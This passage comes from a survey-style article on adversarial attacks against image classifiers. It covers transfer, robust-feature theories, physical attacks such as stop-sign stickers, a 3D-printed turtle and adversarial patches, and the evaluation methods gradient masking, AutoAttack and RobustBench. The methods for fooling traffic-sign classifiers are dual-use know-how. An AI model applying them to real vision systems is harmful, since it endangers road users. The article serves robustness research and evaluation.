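The attack then changes each pixel's value according to the sign of g rather than the sign of the latest gradient. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient at one pixel is 5, then 4, then −2. Then g is 5, 9 and 7, so the pixel keeps getting brighter, whereas the basic method would darken it at the third step.

The varied-inputs attack randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size before each gradient computation. A perturbation that works only when its pattern lines up exactly with ResNet-50's filters does poorly under these changes, so the attack tends to find patterns that survive small shifts. OPS extends this by combining many transformations with random perturbations.

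An ensemble attack averages over several networks. If each network's gradient consists of a shared part and an unrelated part of its own, averaging four gradients leaves the shared part intact and halves the unrelated part. In the benchmark, a momentum attack on four convolutional networks together fooled ViT on 32.2% of the images, compared with 14.5% when it attacked ResNet-50 alone.

Other attacks search for an image where the loss is high for nearby images too, so that a model with a slightly different decision boundary still misclassifies it. The best of these attacks made ViT misclassify 68.4% of images.

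The gains come partly from extra computation, since many recent attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the image at every step. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones, which the newer methods' inventors had often left out of their comparisons.

### Where transfer fails

Adversarial images transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers unless the attack is designed for it, as the 7.5% in the table shows. But they often fail to transfer even between networks of similar design. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual, the other three convolutional networks in the benchmark still correctly labelled between 63% and 82% of the images made by the basic iterative method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, images made for the two larger ResNets fooled ResNet-50 no more often than images made for VGG-16 did.

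One attack that Wang and colleagues ran on the transformer ViT fooled it on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 87.0%, but fooled three other transformers on only 8.4% to 15.7%. Other attacks made on ViT fooled Swin on 51% to 93% of images, so transfer depends heavily on the attack method as well as the pair of networks.

Targeted transfer remains much harder. The basic four-network ensemble attack never produced the chosen label on ViT. The most successful targeted attack on ViT, which learns what combination of image transformations to apply at each step, produced it for 41.5% of images.

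In the benchmark, a network defended by adversarial training mislabelled 39.7% of the images from the basic iterative method and 40.6% of those from the stronger momentum attack. Since the stronger attack made almost no difference, the network probably makes most of these mistakes on clean images too.

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is safe, because an attack built on a different substitute model might have worked. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that testing a model against every relevant substitute may be infeasible.

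### Overlapping subspaces and tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linearity hypothesis to explain transfer, arguing that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, which counts against this explanation. However, two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so gradients can be nearly perpendicular and still agree more than chance would predict.

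Tramèr and colleagues asked how many independent directions lead to an adversarial image. Under a linear approximation, a step of length ε along the gradient g raises the loss by ε‖g‖. If a fraction α of that rise is enough to change the label, the number of mutually perpendicular steps that each achieve it is

k = 1/α², rounded down, up to the number of pixel values

If a fifth of the rise is enough, there are 25 such directions. The more directions each network has, the more likely two networks are to share some.

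For two fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 adversarial directions for the first, 25 of which also fooled the second. Random combinations of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, cites the 25 dimensions as evidence of overlap. But for two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2. The count also depends on the limit on perturbation size, and doubling that limit quadruples the count. Their limit was an ℓ2 length of 5, which is large for MNIST, where pictures of different digits can be less than 5 apart.

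They also measured how far apart the networks' decision boundaries were. Along an adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first's. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop adversarial images from transferring.

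Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account helps explain why boundaries can also disagree. Suppose each picture has two values. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is always close to 0. A classifier with weights (1, 0) is perfectly accurate, and its boundary is about 1 away from each picture. A classifier with weights (1, 10) is equally accurate, but its tilted boundary is only about 0.1 away. A third, with weights (1, −10), has a boundary that is just as close but tilts the other way. The smallest change that fools the second classifier on a cat picture, about (−0.01, −0.1), raises the third's cat score from 1 to almost 2, so it does not fool the third.

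Tanay and Griffin measure tilt from the line that joins the average images of the two classes. Every accurate classifier probably has to respond to changes along that line to some extent, and Tramèr and colleagues tested whether moving images along it is enough to fool classifiers. They moved handwritten 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. People could still read the digits, though some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

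Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial images without being fooled by the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on images of 3s and 7s, and adversarial images transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The linear classifier could not use this clue, because neither pixel is informative alone, but the quadratic one could use it by multiplying the two. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, the linear one through changes to the digit's shape and the quadratic one through changes to the signs of the central pixels, but neither attack worked on the other classifier.

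### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, place the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

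It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small adversarial change to the image can reverse what it predicts. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network may learn faint patterns that people cannot see as readily as it learns ears or a tail. Because these patterns are in the data, other networks are likely to learn them too, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern will transfer to the networks that use it.

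To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They perturbed each picture slightly until an ordinary network misclassified it, for example labelling a dog as a cat, and then recorded the wrong label as the correct one. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. They chose the new labels at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, in the other.

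| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible content would label clean images of dogs as cats and get almost every image wrong. The perturbations must therefore contain information that also helps classify clean images.

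Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on fixed-rule pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. This fits their explanation of transfer, although five designs are a small sample. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide that the fragile features should not count.

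Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) showed that perturbations can also carry a little robust information, which may account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the fixed-rule version controls for this, because its robust features point to the wrong class.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the original test set. Wallace considers the relabelling experiment a special case of learning from errors. If so, a network can learn to classify accurately from wrong labels without relying on fragile features, and the new network may partly be learning how the first one assigns labels.

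Later papers disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible features, and uses this entanglement to make targeted adversarial images that transfer well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful, on the grounds that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

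In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran built adversarial images designed not to transfer. A network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist and claim only that fragile features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Retraining the same network design on the same data may remove such a bug.

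## Visible changes, synthetic images and physical objects

When an attack limits how much the pixels can change, researchers can easily justify assuming that people still see the same object. Many attacks have no such limit, so researchers need another reason for the assumption. For example, rotating a photograph doesn't change the object in it, changing an object's colours preserves its shape, and placing a sticker beside a banana doesn't alter the banana. Only some of the researchers who built these attacks tested the assumption with people.

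### Turning and shifting a picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. This leaves the object's shape and colours unchanged. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, and can search them on a grid. The paper's grid had 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks.

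| Test images | Clean | One random turn and shift | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 random tries | Worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient attack took 200 steps but did about as well on the colour images as a single random rotation and shift. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient steps get stuck on one of them. Under an ℓ∞ limit, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached nearly the same loss from every starting point.

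Adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave almost no protection. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way kept 6.0% accuracy against the grid, and an MNIST network kept 1.2%, far less than the ordinary MNIST network. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked better. Combined with a majority vote over several randomly rotated copies of each test image, it raised accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

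Shifting a picture can push part of an object out of the frame, which could explain some of the mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each image so that nothing was cut off. Accuracy against the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Models trained on much larger datasets are still sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) simulates turning the camera slightly, so that part of the scene leaves the picture at one edge and new content enters at the opposite edge. A shift of one pixel significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of the test images in large models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. This figure is not an error rate, because the representation can change without changing the label.

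### Unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated the object rather than the picture. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles, and rendered them against a plain background in random positions and orientations, without changing their shape or texture. Lighting made little difference to the results.

The ImageNet network Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.2% of the renders that showed the objects from ordinary angles, so it could usually recognise them despite their artificial look. In random poses, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees from a pose that the network recognised was typically enough to cause an error.

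The 3% figure probably exaggerates the gap between the network and people. The random poses include a bus so distant that it covers few pixels and one so close that it fills the frame, and people might also fail to recognize some of these views. Alcorn and colleagues consider assigning a class to every possible pose an ill-posed task.

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses as well, so these rates show that the networks fail on a very large number of the same poses. They are little evidence that a particular attack transfers, even though they are far higher than the usual rates for pixel perturbations. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's wrong labels matched Inception-v3's.

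Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet on rendered poses. Its error rate fell to 6.7% on the 30 training objects but was still 89.2% on other objects from the same classes. The network had mostly learned how the training objects look from all sides.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) also tested people. They were very good at recognizing the objects, while a range of image networks and the vision-language models Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were brittle. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and did well. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks, although they made different mistakes. All the models tested are now at least two years old.

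### Colours and negatives

Another way to keep the object recognisable is to preserve its pattern of light and dark. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (the brightest of red, green and blue). They left the value alone and shifted the other two by the same amounts across the whole picture:

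new hue = (hue + δ_H) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δ_S, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts. It starts by changing only the hue and gradually allows larger changes in saturation, so it tends to find natural-looking pictures first. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of a standard network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network trained on colour-shifted pictures kept an accuracy of 69.1%.

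Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack by citing people's shape bias, the tendency to sort objects by shape more than by colour. This justification is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where a dog recoloured blue should still be labelled a dog, but it would be weaker for ImageNet, which has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes.

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) replaced every pixel value x with 1 − x, as in a photographic negative, which keeps every edge in place. The networks' accuracy fell from 99.2% to 34.7% on MNIST, and from 98.5% to 12.7% on German traffic signs. Ten people classifying the same kinds of sign scored 98.5% on the normal images and 97.3% on the negatives.

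The participants had a chart of all the signs in front of them and could work by elimination, since only one sign is an octagon, for example. Even so, their answers are direct evidence that people could still recognise the true class after the change. The networks failed partly because their training data was narrow. On CIFAR-10, where objects of one class come in many colours, the best network still labelled 47.9% of the negatives correctly, down from 84.0% on normal pictures.

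### Photographs that nobody altered

Hosseini and Poovendran remark that an ordinary photograph which a model gets wrong is an adversarial example with zero perturbation. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 such photographs in 200 classes and called the set ImageNet-A. For dragonflies, the selection went as follows:

1. Download 81,413 dragonfly photographs from the nature website iNaturalist.
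2. Delete every photograph that either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, or for which either gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. Thin out the most common confusions, which left 1,452.
4. Pick 80 clear photographs by eye.

DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images in ImageNet-A, labelled about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. They attribute many of the networks' errors to colour, texture and background. For instance, networks mistook hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels.

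The true class is more certain in this test than in any other in this group, because a camera recorded a real object and a person checked the label. But there is no easier version of each photograph to compare it with. The drop of about 90 percentage points is between two different sets of pictures, so it reflects both the networks' weaknesses and the difficulty of the pictures, in unknown proportions.

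The best models have since reached about the estimated human level on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for the largest in a family of image models from Meta, without any training on ImageNet's labels. But the photographs were chosen because ResNet-50, a network from 2015, misclassified them, and using a current model to choose photographs the same way might well turn up new failures.

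### Fooling images

Fooling images show no real object, so an attacker doesn't have to keep one recognizable to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm. For each class, the algorithm stores the image that the network assigns to that class with the highest confidence. It makes random changes to copies of the stored images and replaces a class's image whenever a new one gets higher confidence for that class.

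The pictures were evolved using two encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel value evolves separately from random noise, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves. Evolution changes the functions and their connections, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture. The indirect encoding produces regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

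| Network's training data | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.1% |

Static worked poorly for most ImageNet classes, though it produced over 99% confidence for 45 of them. The regular patterns often contain something typical of the class, such as the yellow and black of a school bus or the red stitching of a baseball, and people can sometimes guess the network's label from these. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence often fell, so the extra copies had evidently raised it, whether or not they formed an object.

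Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an additional class for fooling images and evolved new images against them. On ImageNet, the networks' median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, evolution kept producing new fooling images that the networks classified with very high confidence, even after many rounds of retraining.

### Searching a generative model

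A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The space of these lists is called the latent space. A conditional generator also takes a class, so the same numbers can produce a cat or a ship. An attacker can search the latent space for numbers that produce a picture the classifier gets wrong. The picture should look real because the generator learned from real pictures. There is no clean original to supply the true class, so the attacker assumes it is the class requested from the generator.

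Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched latent space by evolution, using only the classifier's probabilities. The better of their two scoring rules is

score = 1 − (p₁ − p₂) + 1 − p_k

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and p_k is the probability of the requested class. Of all the pictures generated during the search, the classifier mislabelled 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10.

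The rule scores doubtful pictures higher than confident errors. If the attacker requests a 3 and the classifier gives 50% to 9, 30% to 3 and the rest to other digits, the score is 1 − 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.5. If it gives 99% to 9 and 1% to 3, the score is only 1.01. A picture halfway between two classes for a classifier may also look ambiguous to a person, so a human check is especially important for this search. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people can classify all their pictures correctly, but they describe no procedure for establishing this, and the CIFAR-10 search alone produced almost three million successful attacks.

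In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song and colleagues (2018) determined each picture's true class more reliably, by paying five online workers to label it and taking the majority's answer.

Attackers can also start from a real photograph and edit it freely. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a successful attack of this kind: most people must give the edited picture the same label as the original, the model must classify the original correctly but the edited picture incorrectly, and people must find the two about equally real. To test the last condition, the researchers asked 346 people to rate real and edited photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and allowed the average ratings to differ by up to 0.2.

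All six attacks failed the test. Three changed colours, and three used diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The most convincing attack, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. But it fooled the target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, on only 8.1% of the photographs. Natural Color Fool, a recolouring attack, succeeded on 92.2% but had the worst rating, −1.69. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift was very effective on CIFAR-10 but fooled this network only 14.2% of the time.

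These ratings measure whether a picture looks edited, not whether its class has changed. A lizard with an unnatural red cast looks edited but is still plainly a lizard, and a convincing picture might show a different class. One of the diffusion attacks, ACA, produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, and those pictures need a separate test of the first condition.

### Printed photographs

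In a physical attack, the attacker controls the object but not the camera. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles to such attacks, including lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing.

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to show that adversarial images can still fool a classifier when seen through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs with Inception-v3. The network correctly classified about 80% of the clean photographs and about 36% of the adversarial ones made with FGSM at ε = 16.

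The iterative attack towards the least likely class was the stronger attack on digital images but the less effective one on printed images. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 1% on the original files, but accuracy was 60% after the images were printed and photographed. The attack's many small steps produce a finely balanced pattern, which slight blurring or a change in colour can disrupt.

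### Optimising over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the expected disturbances into the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered object x′ that does best on average:

maximise the average, over viewing conditions t, of log P(target class | t(x′))

Here t(x′) is the picture that a camera would take of x′ under conditions t. The attack must also keep the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) small. The attacker cannot average over every possible view, so at each step the attack randomly samples angles, distances, lighting levels and printing errors, simulates a picture for each sample, and averages the gradients.

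Suppose the correct class leads by 1.5 points in each of three views. One pattern lowers the lead by 6 in the front view but raises it by 1 in the two side views, so it fools the classifier only from the front. Another lowers the lead by 2 in every view and fools the classifier from all three. An attacker targeting only the front view would choose the first pattern. An attacker targeting the average over all three views would choose the second, because it lowers the lead by an average of 2, compared with 1.33 for the first.

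Athalye and colleagues attacked solid objects by changing only their surface colours. They 3D-printed a turtle with "rifle" as the target class and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2, and something else in 16. The attack was less successful on a baseball with "espresso" as the target class. Inception-v3 labelled it espresso in 59 photographs, a baseball in 10, and something else in 31. People can see the odd colouring but can still recognise the objects by their shape.

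### Road signs and the objection from detectors

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a similar method to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every test photograph taken from a fixed position and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers are obvious, but they look like ordinary vandalism and leave the word "STOP" readable.

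Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that this was the wrong test for a car, because the classifier received a picture cropped to the sign, whereas a car needs a detector that can first find the sign in a whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published footage of these signs, and both still found them. They argued that a detector processes a sign at many sizes and draws its own, slightly inaccurate box around it, which disrupts a pattern designed for a neat crop.

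The title limits its claim with the word "currently", and later that year three of the same researchers fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, although they needed large and conspicuous changes. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO missed altered stop signs in over 85% of indoor video frames. Outdoors, it missed a sign covered by a full poster in 72.5% of frames and one with stickers in 63.5%. The objection therefore holds for attacks designed against a classifier, but detectors have the same kind of weakness.

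### Patches and recent attacks on signs

An adversarial patch can fool a classifier without altering the object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a round, brightly coloured sticker over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their demonstration, a network labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but switched to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed sticker was placed beside it.

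The banana remains fully visible, but the scene now contains a second, striking object. A classifier that gives the whole picture one label can identify only one of them, and a person might reasonably name the sticker first. The label "toaster" is still wrong, because the sticker is not a toaster. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) showed that in digital images, a patch covering about 2% of the picture, and none of the main object, can be enough to cause a misclassification.

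Researchers have recently tried to make physical attacks less conspicuous. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model on about 4,500 pictures of damaged and undamaged traffic signs. Their attack searches the model's latent space for rust, fading or dirt that makes a classifier misread the sign, using only the classifier's confidence scores. Across eight networks, including three transformers, it succeeded on an average of 91% of signs in one dataset and 93% in another. After adversarial training on such damage, one network still misread about half of the attacked signs in the first dataset.

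In a test with 32 people, the artificially damaged signs scored 3.66 out of 5 for realism, close to the 4.17 for real signs. Signs attacked with simulated laser beams scored 2.17, and those attacked with simulated shadows scored 1.66. The participants rated realism but did not name the signs, so the test does not show that people could still read them. The physical evidence is also limited. Irshad and colleagues printed a 50 speed limit sign and photographed it indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles, but they present the misread photographs as examples and give no success rate.

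## How the success of an attack is measured

Researchers use four main measures to compare attacks:

- The fooling rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Some researchers count every change of label as a success, while others count only images that the model labelled correctly beforehand.
- Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure.
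- The median perturbation size is the middle value of the sizes of the successful perturbations.
- The query count is the number of times the attack runs the model, usually as an average or median over successful attacks.

These measures can rank two attacks differently. In this invented example, both attacks have a limit of 8/255 and try to change the labels of five images. The table gives the size of each successful perturbation, in brightness steps, and the number of queries.

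| Image | Label before the attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 2 steps, 900 queries | 6 steps, 100 queries |
| 2 | Right | 2 steps, 1,000 queries | 6 steps, 200 queries |
| 3 | Right | Fails | 7 steps, 300 queries |
| 4 | Wrong | 3 steps, 1,100 queries | Fails |
| 5 | Wrong | 3 steps, 1,200 queries | Fails |

If every change of label counts, A has a fooling rate of 80% and B one of 60%, but on images 4 and 5, A only replaces one wrong label with another. Robust accuracy is 20% under A and 0% under B, so B is the stronger attack. A has the smaller median perturbation (2.5 steps against 6), and B has the lower median query count (200 against 1,050). The medians ignore failures, so if A had fooled the model only on image 1, its median perturbation would be even smaller, though it would be a much worse attack.

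Published comparisons have often been unequal as well. Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers test each new attack with their own settings and number of passes through the model. Their benchmark, AttackBench, limits every attack to the same number of passes and measures how close each one comes to the best possible result.

### Gradient masking

A network can resist one attack and still be easy to fool with another. A common reason is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker. This made defensive distillation look strong. Suppose the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, which multiplies its inputs by 3 and 4, first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input now leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero. But a picture with a score of 5 is hardly any safer. Lowering the inputs by 0.7 and 0.8 still brings the score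 down to −0.3, and an attacker can find this change by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence can cause this problem, and a remedy for each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. This is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
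- Some defences transform the image at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs, using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle.
- Some defences process the image in a long loop, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables that avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of them added.

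The other two defences used adversarial training and did not mask their gradients. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later attacks have lowered that figure only slightly, and the RobustBench leaderboard now lists 44.04% for a network trained this way.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, or an attack with no limit on the size of its changes sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example of the last sign. An iterative attack with momentum still left one network with 16% accuracy at a limit of 255/255, which allows any change to the picture. Tests like these mostly give a yes-or-no answer, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the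 degree of masking instead.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that hardly any researchers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to the level of an undefended model or another ordinary baseline. They chose the thirteen to cover a range of strategies, so their findings don't give a failure rate for all defences, but they dropped none after seeing the results.

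The earlier tests had often reused an attack that broke another defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Much of their work was choosing a suitable loss. Some of the earlier tests used a loss that could reach its maximum without changing the label, so even a perfect search might have failed to change it.

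One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which values it keeps, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### A fixed set of attacks

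AutoAttack takes the opposite approach and runs the same four attacks on every network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as follows:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, untargeted.
2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, targeted.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a targeted attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

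A network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on that image. Croce and Hein combine different attacks for two reasons. First, some attacks fail badly on certain networks, but at least one of the four always worked well in their tests. Second, two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows how the results of different attacks combine, using 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network labelled 46 of the clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of those, leaving 27, and Auto-PGD with DLR then fooled it on one more. Robust accuracy was therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%, compared with 58% under plain PGD. On the full test, the same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, so an estimate from 50 images can be several percentage points off.

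AutoAttack became popular largely because it has no settings to adjust. Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and a badly chosen step size for the attack can make the defence look stronger than it is. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, one of AutoAttack's component attacks, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images.

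### The most robust networks

RobustBench ranks networks by the best available estimate of their robust accuracy, which may come from AutoAttack or from a stronger submitted attack. To make a standard test meaningful, Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the main causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified.

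| Images and limit | Most robust network | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two figures are not directly comparable because the perturbation limit for ImageNet is half as large.

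AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness, so the RobustBench leaderboard also needs results from other attacks. MeanSparse, which is second on CIFAR-10, adds an operation to the leading network. Under AutoAttack, this seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack with Auto-PGD and BPDA reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. RobustBench lists a larger correction for k-Winners-Take-All, from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one run of Auto-PGD.

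In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Bunzel also calculated how much accuracy the 186 robust networks lose on clean images. Where figures exist for ordinary networks of exactly the same design, the average loss ranges from 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit to 14 on CIFAR-100.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe the leading CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. They estimate that with this approach, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

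### When the label no longer holds

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if the attacked images still belong to their original classes. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, and the team members then labelled the clean versions.

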